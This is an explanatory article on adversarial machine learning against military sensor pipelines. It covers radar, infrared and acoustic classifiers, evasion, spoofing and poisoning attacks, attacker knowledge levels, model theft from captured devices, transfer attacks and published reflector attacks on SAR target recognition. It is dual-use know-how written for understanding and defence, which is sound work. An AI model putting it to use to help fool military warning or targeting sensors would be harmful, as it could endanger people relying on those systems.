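# Adversarial machine learning against military sensor pipelines

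## What is a military sensor pipeline, and where can it be attacked?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spam filters were an early subject, in 2004, and image classifiers became the main one about a decade later. Armed forces increasingly use learned software to interpret radar, infrared and acoustic signals, and an opponent gains when that software is wrong. Alhajjar (2022) points out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, that the people who developed machine-learning techniques did not design them for contests with intelligent opponents.

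A sensor pipeline runs from a sensor through signal processing, detection, classification, tracking and fusion to a human operator, and the learned software is one part of it. An attacker can interfere at several points, and the point of entry largely determines what the attacker needs and who else would be fooled.

### What early warning covers

Early warning means detecting a threat in time to respond. In missile warning, satellites watch for the heat of a launch. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) recounts the history of the best-known American system, the Defense Support Program, which launched its first satellite in 1970 to deter a Soviet first strike and retired its last two in September 2026. Its infrared sensors detected missile launches in Iraq in 1991, but they also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, so a person or a program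 has to distinguish launches from other sources of heat.

Air warning is the second branch. It is part of aerospace warning, which the Government of Canada's *North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)* page defines as detecting aircraft, missiles or space vehicles that might threaten North America. Drones have made air warning harder because small, slow, low-flying ones can resemble birds on radar.

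Undersea surveillance relies on sound. The U.S. Navy's *Commander, Undersea Surveillance* page describes a network of fixed and mobile systems that detect, classify, track and report submarines, surface ships and some aircraft. Those four steps make up nearly the whole pipeline.

### What the sensors measure

A radar transmits radio pulses and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance. An echo that returns after a millisecond has travelled 300 kilometres, so the object is 150 kilometres away. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the radial velocity, the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) models the received signal as the sum of the target's echo, clutter (echoes from ground, sea or buildings) and noise. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines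 echoes gathered along a flight path into an image. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory by Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, stresses how much the echo of a single object varies with viewing angle, surroundings and radar settings. Training data rarely cover all of that variation, and an adversary can look for the gaps.

An infrared warning sensor measures the heat radiation arriving from each direction without transmitting a signal, and turns it into an image. The brightness of an object in the image depends on its temperature, its surface and the air in between. A single sensor gives a good bearing but can't measure distance directly. A distant missile may fill only a few pixels, so its change in brightness over time can matter more than its shape.

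Acoustic sensors measure small changes in pressure. Underwater acoustic sensors are called hydrophones, and an array of them can find the direction of a sound from differences in its arrival time. Software usually converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time, in which engines and propellers appear as steady lines. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, the Navy's Cold War seabed arrays could detect less than a watt of radiated sound at several hundred kilometres. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise near Hawaii in which helicopters dropped floating hydrophones and a machine learning system helped the crews identify targets. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system, said that operators retrained the models on new sounds within minutes.

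### From echo to operator

When a radar receives an aircraft's echo, it first combines the signals from its antenna elements to favour one direction, which is called beamforming. A matched filter then slides a copy of the transmitted pulse along the recording and produces a peak where the two match. Further processing produces a grid of cells, each containing the energy at one distance and speed. These steps are classical signal processing, and engineers can calculate how they behave.

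Detection decides which cells hold something. The standard tool is a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) test, which compares each cell with the average power of its neighbours and reports a detection when the ratio exceeds a factor α. For plain noise with exponentially distributed power, and N neighbouring cells, the factor that holds the false-alarm probability at P is

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

With sixteen neighbours and P at one in a thousand, α is about 8.6. Raising α gives fewer false alarms (reports of threats that are absent) but more misses (failures to report threats that are present). At that value of P, a radar that tests a million cells per scan would produce about a thousand false alarms each time, which the later stages have to remove.

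Neural networks now compete with CFAR here. Deep (many-layered) networks are already used for target detection, parameter estimation and classification, according to *Deep Learning-based Techniques for Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025). *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compares a network with a matched filter plus CFAR at a target false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Trained on a basic data set, the network did worse than the classical method. After the researchers enriched the data, partly with empty recordings, it did clearly better. They had chosen a very hard detection problem, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary conditions. Still, the improvement came from the training data, which an adversary may be able to influence. Classical tests also keep some advantages. *Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection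 in mmWave Automotive Radar* (2025), on car radar, finds that learned detectors perform much better but are hard to explain and hard to run on small onboard computers.

Classification labels the detection, and it is the stage that machine learning has changed most. Military engineers call the software automatic target recognition (ATR). Many designs are hybrids. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (2026), a survey on finding radar signals in a shared radio band, describes the usual arrangement, in which CFAR flags candidates and a neural network confirms them or dismisses them as interference. A single network can also do both detection and classification if its designers include "background" as a class alongside the target types. If an attacker fools the network in a hybrid, it may dismiss a real target, but the system can keep the CFAR detection for someone to check. A merged network leaves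 no such record unless its designers add one.

For detectors that must both find and label objects, researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 percent. Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. A report counts as right only if the label is correct and the box drawn around the object fits well enough. As the confidence threshold for reporting an object falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all object classes. Classifiers exceed 99 percent accuracy on MSTAR, a public 1990s set of radar images of ten vehicle types, when each image shows one centred, cropped vehicle. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett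 and colleagues trained a detector to find and label the same vehicles in larger scenes, and it reached a mAP of 57 percent. An operator cannot use this figure to predict daily false alarms, because mAP summarises performance over many thresholds and a deployed system runs at one.

Tracking links detections over time. The classical method is the Kalman filter, which predicts a target's next position, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate according to how reliable each is. A false detection that appears once and fits no plausible path tends to be dropped. Statistical methods remain strong at this stage, but learned trackers now exist too. *Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) cites a comparison of learned trackers with random finite set methods, a statistical family that treats the number of targets as unknown.

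Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors into one judgement. In the RAND study's scenario, software analyses camera images, SAR and intercepted signals, a fusion system weighs the detections, and people review the positive ones. Fusion can use a fixed statistical rule or a learned model, and the Pentagon wants more learned models. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports a September 2026 call for software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts would go to an analyst, to a human supervisor, or straight into automated workflows, where there would be no person at the end of the chain who might notice that a report makes no sense.

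### Why trained networks have weak points

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learned model misreads it. Let f be a trained classifier and x an input that it classifies correctly. Goodwin and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as a change r such that

‖r‖ < ε and f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

The bars denote the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any single value, and ε is the limit on that size. For photographs, researchers usually choose ε small enough that a person would not notice the change. That convention suits raw radar echoes poorly because people don't look at them directly. A sensible limit for radar would depend on what changes an opponent could physically make.

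A small r can have a large effect because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier adds 10,000 pixel values, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and decides by the total. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. If every pixel instead changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 100. A neural network is a long chain of such weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps between them, so small changes can add up in the same way at each layer. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail against a tiny, deliberately chosen change. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can calculate an effective change, while other attackers have to work with less information.

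Training does little to remove such directions, because it rewards accuracy on typical inputs. Goodwin and colleagues add that training for accuracy tends to produce intricate boundaries between classes, with the hardest cases so close to a boundary that a small change moves them across it. Another possible explanation is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but do not survive small changes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention this explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST.

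Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a more mechanical cause of adversarial vulnerability. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere slightly with one another, and an attacker can make many of these small disturbances add up. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, vulnerability generally rose with overlap, and adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, reduced both. In a real image network, they could test only whether robustness affects overlap, not the reverse, and only with an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*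 (2026) connects the two accounts. In its experiments, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial attacks work, so most defences rest on trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new attack techniques may defeat them.

### Evasion, spoofing and poisoning

An evasion attack targets a trained model through the inputs it receives during use. The model may give the wrong label even when the sensor works properly and the data looks normal to an analyst.

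In spoofing, the opponent places a false signal or object in the physical scene. The sensor measures it correctly, but the result misleads the person or software interpreting it. If a decoy returns the same echo as a real vehicle, a classifier that labels it a vehicle has processed the signal properly. Better training on the same signal would not help, and a human analyst would probably make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that because false radar transmissions could deceive both people and software, an opponent able to produce them has little reason to use a disturbance that fools only the software.

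The two can overlap, because an opponent can also carry out an evasion attack by altering a real object. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether a competent analyst, or an unrelated algorithm, would read the same data correctly. If so, the fault is in the model. This test is weaker for radar than for photographs, because reading SAR images takes special training.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An opponent corrupts the training data so that the model later makes errors, either in general or on chosen cases. One kind gives the model a backdoor, a hidden tendency to make errors when a chosen trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the later input. Goodwin and colleagues think the threat is realistic in ballistic missile defence, even with guarded data, because the defender learns partly from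 watching the opponent's tests, and the opponent decides what those tests reveal.

An attacker can use any of these attacks to cause misses or to cause false alarms, which can exhaust the people who review them. Zhang and colleagues call the first aim stealth and the second deception by decoys. Their study examined only stealth.

### Digital, simulated-physical and physical attacks

A digital attack edits the data directly, pixel by pixel or sample by sample. Most academic attacks begin this way because it takes few resources and is easy to repeat. Outside the laboratory, it requires access to the opponent's computers, and Zhang and colleagues observe that an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. They therefore assume that a realistic opponent must act on the physical world.

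A simulated-physical attack includes a model of the physics between the object and the data, and its results are only as good as that model. Goodwin and colleagues moved toward this kind of attack by disturbing the simulated radar signal before the software formed an image from it, which they considered more realistic than altering finished pixels. However, their change did not have to correspond to anything an opponent could build. Other researchers place attacks in simulated scenes. According to *AdvScene* (2026), a simulator allows much more systematic variation in viewpoint than a fixed set of photographs, but is less realistic.

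A physical attack uses real objects in front of a real sensor. The alteration has to remain effective after the object is made and the sensor measures it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists camera distortion, interference and incomplete radar echoes among the measurement problems. An attack can lose much of its strength in this process. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patterns lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while the printed versions lowered it only to 0.90.

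Zhang and colleagues also found, in a trial with a drone and a Jeep, that attacks can be much weaker in the field than in digital tests. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of three detection models, and their digital attacks cut detection almost to zero on all three. In the field, the effect depended heavily on the drone's altitude and vanished once the Jeep became small in the image. Without the adversarial patterns, all three models located the Jeep in most frames, even though the researchers had expected desert conditions to challenge two of them.

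A successful digital attack proves that the model has a weak point, which someone may still be able to exploit even if one field trial fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers treat simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests (real equipment that receives simulated signals) and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence. Most of the evidence for radar comes from simulation, and every successful academic attack on MSTAR classifiers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was digital.

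## What can an attacker know and touch?

Most published attacks on classifiers start with a complete copy of the target model. Someone attacking a military radar would seldom have one, and the attacks they could use depend on what they know about the radar and what access they have to it.

Researchers classify attackers by their knowledge of the model and access to it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model: its architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), its weights (the numbers set in training) and its training data. Researchers study this case mainly to see how a system would fare against the worst possible opponent (NIST, 2025). A grey-box attacker has part of this knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to query it (send it inputs and read the outputs).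 A hidden-box attacker usually can't even query it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, lists all four as levels it will test (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025).

The closest research definition to hidden-box is the "no-box" setting in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), where the attacker sees neither the training data nor the model's outputs and has only a few samples that the model would probably label correctly. In *Exploiting feature rich image locations for adversarial attacks*, Blose and Kane (2025) propose a "box-agnostic" scenario, which also gives the attacker less access than black-box. They observe that researchers have put more effort into making attacks work in the physical world than into how attackers would get the information they need.

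Sources define "black-box" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has no access to the target and must build a substitute, while NIST's black-box attacker can usually query the real model. Military attackers are especially likely to lack query access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticised such overloaded terms and instead listed the separate things an attacker might know. It argued that any convincing test of a defence should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the right to query. That is a prudent rule for testing because secrets leak, but most opponents in the field have less knowledge and access than this.

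### A customer with a car

An attacker who wants a car's sign-recognition software to overlook a stop sign first needs to get the car. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers computed altered signs on two publicly available types of detector and then tried them on the cars. The attacker can drive past a sign, check the dashboard to see whether the car has recognised it, and try again.

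The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack method, stand-in model, sign and car, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, against an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. All the tests took place in bright sun at five miles an hour, so they give little evidence of how the attacks would perform in rain or at motorway speeds.

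The 6.67 percent success rate understates the threat from an attacker who owns the right car. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on the same car, on which the researchers had tried six versions. The owner of that car could learn in an afternoon which two of the six work, and could keep using them until the manufacturer changed the software. Reading the literature would not have identified those two, because the attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed on all four cars, and one of the two that worked had a rate of only 18.9 percent.

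A simple calculation shows what retrying is worth. If each new variant has a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who can try 100 variants finds at least one that works with probability

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

An attacker with a single try has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. Retrying is easier against online services because the attacker doesn't have to travel. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, and some need only its final label, without a confidence score.

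### What real attackers do with that freedom

People who attack commercial systems for money seem to use much cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes the case of ID.me, a face-recognition service that American states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs to get past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

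NIST also describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. For network intrusion detection, which looks for hostile traffic on computer networks, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients, the calculations that most white-box attacks rely on.

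These cases are biased toward attacks that someone noticed. A sophisticated attack that made the phishing detector confidently approve a page would never have reached the pile of uncertain pages, and ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed. The evidence therefore shows that crude attacks are common, but it can't show that refined ones are absent. Still, an attacker who can succeed with a wig has no reason to compute an attack, and the evidence fits the argument in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and Vaishnavi, 2024) that researchers have granted attackers too much access and so produced attacks that correspond poorly to real situations.

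### The same steps against a warning radar

An opponent who wants a warning radar to mistake a drone for a bird can't rent the radar to test against. The opponent may know roughly what kind of network classifies the echoes, but will usually not know its weights, its training data or the processing that comes before it. The opponent can probe the radar by flying an aircraft past it, but the resulting classification appears in the other side's operations room.

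The opponent can watch for a reaction, such as a fighter taking off. If there is none, the radar may have missed the aircraft, or the operators may have identified it correctly and decided to do nothing, perhaps to avoid revealing what they can see. The opponent cannot tell which happened. Each flight also gives the defender a new recording to study, so repeated trials carry a risk that the car owner does not face.

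An adversarial attack on a military system may also stop working quickly. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack works only once if the defender notices it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. They estimate that a software update takes hours and that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. But they concede that defenders are poorly placed to notice a missed detection, because it leaves them nothing to review. Both sides may therefore lack feedback.

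An attack that fools the model most of the time may still fail against the whole system. In three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the software kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute after the sign was gone. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the camera could recognise it. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks by that standard, some with published success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent succeeded 6.6 percent of the time or less, even with white-box access.

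Zhang and colleagues make a similar calculation for a vehicle filmed from the air. At 30 frames a second, an attack that works on 99 percent of frames still leaves 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a good tracking program. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so real errors would cluster and leave longer gaps between detections. A surveillance radar may measure each target only once every several seconds, which gives the tracker far fewer chances to recover.

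### What a state can get

An opponent in war has resources that a fraudster lacks. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes how an opponent could gain white-box access to a military model. An insider could take the model during a collaboration between partner countries. An opponent could also intercept it while several parties were training it together over a network, steal it by breaking into computers, or recover it from hardware. Recovering it from hardware is easiest if the military has built on an open-source model, because part of the work is already public.

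An opponent who captures a device can test it on a bench as often as necessary. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) surveys how someone who has a device can recover a network's architecture and weights, either from its outputs for chosen inputs or from physical measurements of the chip while it runs. This threat is greater for drones and missiles, which crash in enemy territory, than for warning satellites and large radars.

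A captured device can still be useful to an attacker even if its software is outdated. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers built an attack on one self-driving model and tested it on related versions, to imitate a car whose maker had updated it. The attack worked about as well as when they knew the exact weights. But the original and related models used the same type of image-processing network at the front, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would perform after a complete redesign.

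The opponent also controls the objects under observation. A state designs its own aircraft and missiles, can measure them with its own radars for years, and decides what they look like when it uses them. It can also influence what the defender's model learns by choosing what to show in its tests. A fraudster can alter a face or a web page, but rarely has years to prepare or access to an intelligence service.

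An attacker who has the model still needs a way to deliver the attack. Van Lier and colleagues treat delivery as a separate problem that requires access to the model's input, such as the camera or its data stream. They suggest that an opponent might gain this access through a supplier, a remote software update or a maintenance visit. Their attack needed it because it was digital, but a physical attack would not.

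The TNO researchers judge the probability of a successful white-box attack to be generally low, because layers of encryption, access controls and physical security protect military systems. They add that the potentially severe consequences make these systems attractive targets. They estimate neither the probability nor the severity, so their judgement rests on general security practice. It also covers only successful attacks, which require both stealing the model and delivering the attack. Theft alone may be more likely, and a stolen model would still be useful for planning a physical attack.

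### Working from a stand-in

An attacker without access to the real model can train a surrogate, compute an attack against it, and hope the attack transfers to the real one. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, so a change that crosses one model's boundary often crosses another's. To train the surrogate, the attacker needs suitable data and has to guess the real model's design.

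Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly. The researchers attacked it under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. In every case except the white-box one, the attacker trained a surrogate and guessed wrongly about anything unknown.

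| Attacker's position | Has the weights | Has the training data | Knows the architecture | Accuracy left after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Not needed | Yes | 8% |
| "Incomplete full knowledge" | No | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| "Partial knowledge" | No | Yes | No | 16% |
| "Minimal knowledge" | No | No | Yes | 15% |
| Black-box | No | No | No | 18% |

With ten equally common classes, guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The white-box attack pushed the network's accuracy below that level, and the black-box attack left it only slightly above. Taken at face value, these results mean that complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy.

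CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, is a weak basis for such a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its pictures are so similar in style that the attacker could train a surrogate very like the target without having the same data. When they blurred the attacker's pictures to imitate a different sensor, the network's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent. Blurring is a mild change, but an opponent's own radar may use another frequency and resolution, and may have recorded other vehicles on other ground from other angles. The attack was also digital, so the attacker could change any pixel. The researchers warn that results will vary by case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the experiment on models it uses.

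They also advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data first. Their results support protecting the weights better than they support protecting the data, since an attacker who knew only the architecture did one point more damage than one who had only the data. That gap is too small to show whether architecture or data helps an attacker more, and they note that such details gave the attacker only minor advantages.

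A defender can prepare for theft by keeping spare models, so that a stolen one can be retired and the thief has only a surrogate for its replacement. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the training data among three models. Under a black-box attack, the three models' accuracy fell to between 10 and 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Each of the three had learned from less data and was easier to fool, so the precaution did more harm than good unless theft was likely.

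### Transfer between sensor models

Newer studies on sensor data find transfer rates that range from almost nothing to higher than white-box success. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare two overhead images of the same place and label what has changed. Attacks succeeded 88.11 percent of the time on average against the model they were computed for, and 4.43 percent against other models. The highest transfer rate between two different models was 26.59 percent, and those two used the same encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. The rate in the opposite direction was 12.76 percent, so a good surrogate model is not necessarily an easy target.

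*SAIPAS* (2025) is a simulated-physical study of attacks on classifiers of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Attacks computed on one compact surrogate fooled a different network 76.9 percent of the time, more than in the white-box case. Attacks computed on the other surrogates were weaker against a new network, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target whatever the surrogate.

Both studies changed the network. A real opponent would probably have the wrong sensor data as well, and van Lier and colleagues found that an attack made for one type of camera lost most of its effect on another. The high rate in *SAIPAS* shows that an unknown design doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't give a defender a realistic probability of attack.

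Averages also hide the attacker's main difficulty, which is predicting whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found this nearly impossible to do reliably. The tests on cars support their finding, since the published rates pointed to the wrong attacks. A customer can try several examples on the product, but an opponent who can't query the radar must choose one without knowing whether it belongs to the 4 percent or the 77. That is a serious objection to relying on such an attack for a planner who needs near-certainty on the first day of a war. It matters less to an opponent who would attack anyway and regards a confused classifier as a bonus.

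### Where the contrast weakens

Some commercial systems are as closed as military ones. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed people who work with AI about what outsiders could reach. In 32.8 percent of cases outsiders could submit inputs and see the results, but in 25.1 percent they could not submit queries or access the data, model or outputs. Intrusion detectors also tend to be closed, because their makers do not design them to accept outside queries.

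Military systems are less closed when developers start from public components. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, so developers often take one already trained on ordinary photographs and adapt it with a smaller military dataset, as the TNO researchers did for their vehicle detector. An opponent who identifies the public starting point has part of the final model, and the change-detection results suggest that a shared encoder helps an attack transfer. Zhang and colleagues add that an opponent who knows only that an image-recognition system exists can be fairly sure what family of network it uses. Guessing the specific public model is harder. Van Lier and colleagues think open-source models make attacks easier to create, but they call the effectiveness of such attacks unknown because there are so many models to choose from.

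*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that hardened models help most when a break-in has already exposed the data or when the developer ships the model to users who can take it apart. The second case applies to a phone app from the day of release, and to a battlefield drone once one of its type comes down in enemy-held territory.

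## How well do published attacks on radar classifiers work?

Researchers have repeatedly fooled radar classifiers on more than half of the images tested, and sometimes on nearly all. Nearly every attack targeted classifiers of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, most used vehicle images from the MSTAR dataset, and all were run entirely on computers. How well they would work against a radar in use depends on what an opponent can change from outside it.

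### From echo to image

An attacker who wants to fool a camera can print a pattern, and the camera will record something close to it. Attacking a radar is less direct because the attacker can change only the echoes, and software then combines many of them into an image.

The signal model that Goodwin and colleagues used for their simulated radar shows what this means. For a pulse sent from position p at frequency f, a point on the target at distance R_p returns the signal

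E = E_T(f) · exp(−i4πf·R_p/c),

where E_T(f) is the target's own response and c is the speed of light. The exponential term records the phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle after travelling out and back. At 10 gigahertz, a change of 1.5 centimetres in distance takes the phase through a full cycle. As the aircraft flies along, the phase therefore changes in a pattern that differs for each spot on the ground. To compute a pixel, the software checks how well all the recorded phases match the pattern expected from that spot.

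Every pixel depends on the whole set of echoes, and one small reflecting object produces a bright spot with fainter traces around it. A digital attack can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, but the result may be an image that no real scene could produce. The usual safeguard, a limit on the size of the change, doesn't prevent this because, as *SAIPAS* points out, an image can stay numerically very close to the original and still violate the physics of the radar.

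People find SAR images much harder to read than photographs, which also affects how well an attack has to be hidden. Zhang and colleagues at RAND doubt that a layperson could tell MSTAR's vehicles apart, and they assume in their scenario that people can analyse only a small share of the incoming data. *SAIPAS* concludes that attackers have less need to be subtle, since the victim probably relies on software to interpret the images.

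An attacker would still have some reason to hide. The RAND researchers note that bright spots in SAR images are usually man-made and that simple image processing can find them without machine learning. A cluster of bright spots might lead the defender to send a camera for a closer look. A change to a radar image should therefore be judged by whether it would trigger a review. Attack studies more often measure how far the altered image differs from the original, which is a poor substitute.

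### From pixel edits to simulated reflectors

Early work on radar borrowed its methods from photography. *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024), a set of slides by a US government researcher, describes a 2020 study by Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues that went further. They altered finished images in the MSTAR data set, but in a second data set they altered the raw radar data and then formed the images from it.

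Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, restricted the attacker to changes that simple reflecting shapes could cause. They used a standard model of how such shapes return radar waves to compute the bright spots the shapes would produce, then added those spots to MSTAR images. They tested the attack on eight neural networks, using 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of each network fooled the networks on 53.7 to 87.2 percent of the images on average, depending on how much the attacker could add.

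The researchers then compared the reflector attack with eight pixel attacks of roughly equal strength. Some pixel attacks did better at first, but their results often varied between networks. One widely used pixel attack fooled one network on every image and another on about 2 percent. The attacks differed more after the researchers cleaned up the images with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Seven of the eight pixel attacks then succeeded on less than 7 percent of images, including one that had succeeded on 96.1 percent before. The success rate of the weakest version of the reflector attack fell only from 53.7 to 40.1 percent.

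Many early pixel results are therefore weak evidence about radars whose processing includes even mild smoothing. Filtering isn't a proven defence, however, because the pixel attacks weren't designed to survive it, and one kept most of its effect anyway. The evidence from simulated reflections is also limited, because Peng and colleagues added them to existing images and left real-world trials to later work.

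### An attack from an unknown direction

Peng and colleagues computed each attack for a single image, which assumes the attacker knows where the radar will be. Because echoes vary with viewing angle, such an attack may fail from another direction. *SAIPAS*, a study from Adelaide University, drops that assumption and looks for one arrangement of reflectors that works from many directions. Its simulation computes the signal the reflectors would return at each angle and runs it through the same image-forming steps as a real SAR system.

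The fooling rate is the share of images that the classifier gets right without the attack but wrong with it. The white-box attack had a fooling rate of 69.1 percent against a compact network designed for SAR, which was 99.6 percent accurate without an attack. A random arrangement with the same all-round coverage reached 7.4 percent. The network could therefore cope with bright spots in general, and most of the damage came from weaknesses specific to that network.

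The rate rose to 99.2 percent when the attacker knew the viewing angle exactly, as earlier simulated-physical studies assumed. The researchers measured this by testing each attack on the same image for which they had computed it. When the attacker's estimate of the angle could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate was 47.3 percent. The very high rates in earlier studies are therefore partly due to the assumption that the attacker knows the radar's position in advance. The Adelaide researchers declined to rank their attack against others because assumptions about what the attacker can do vary so much between studies that a high rate may only reflect a lack of realism.

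The simulation of this attack ignores shadowing and waves that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, so it may overstate the range of angles from which the attack works. The attacker must also know the radar's specifications accurately. The reflectors have to be set up again if the vehicle moves, which is a serious restriction for protecting a vehicle in use.

According to *SAIPAS*, nobody has published a validated test of such an attack from start to finish, with real objects on the ground and a real SAR system flying past. Governments may have run secret trials, so the lack of published tests doesn't prove that the attacks fail. But a defender can't use 69.1 percent as an estimate of what would happen in the field. In the drone trial described earlier, a camera attack did much worse in the real test than in the digital one, and no comparable published trial has measured the drop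 for radar.

### What happened when the defender retrained

Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied whether an opponent could hide vehicles from a SAR detector with cheap reflectors. They simulated the reflections and added them to test images for the detector described earlier, which finds and labels MSTAR vehicles in larger scenes. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 57 to 32 percent when the reflections coincided with vehicles. When the researchers scattered the reflectors at random over the scene, mAP stayed at 57 percent.

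*SAIPAS* placed reflectors at random in a large scene, where most land far from any vehicle, so its RAND result mainly shows that bright spots elsewhere don't disturb the detector. The Adelaide test placed them at random in a small image around one vehicle, and they still had little effect, which is stronger evidence that careful arrangement matters.

The RAND researchers then retrained the detector on images that contained the reflections, and mAP recovered to 56 percent. The altered images evidently still held enough information to identify the vehicles, but the original detector had failed to use it. Defenders can repair such a fault in software. They could not do so if a reflection were strong enough to cover the vehicle's echo, because the image would no longer contain the information needed to identify it. The researchers did not test reflectors of that size.

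The recovery is limited evidence because the researchers retrained and tested against the same known disturbance. An opponent who learned of the update could compute a new attack. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test, training a network on simulated reflections and then attacking it afresh. Its accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 8.1 to 46.3 percent, but it still misclassified more than half of the images. Retraining also works only once the defender has noticed the attack.

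The RAND researchers conclude from their results that, digital attacks aside, target recognition software does not appear to add a weakness to SAR that an opponent would exploit in practice. So far, no published field trial contradicts the claim about practical use. *SAIPAS* makes it harder to maintain that the software adds no weakness, because the difference between 7.4 and 69.1 percent in that paper comes from the classifier. An opponent might still prefer radar decoys or jamming.

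### Training on attacked signals

The most common defence is adversarial training, and with radar the defender can alter either the finished training images or the signals behind them.

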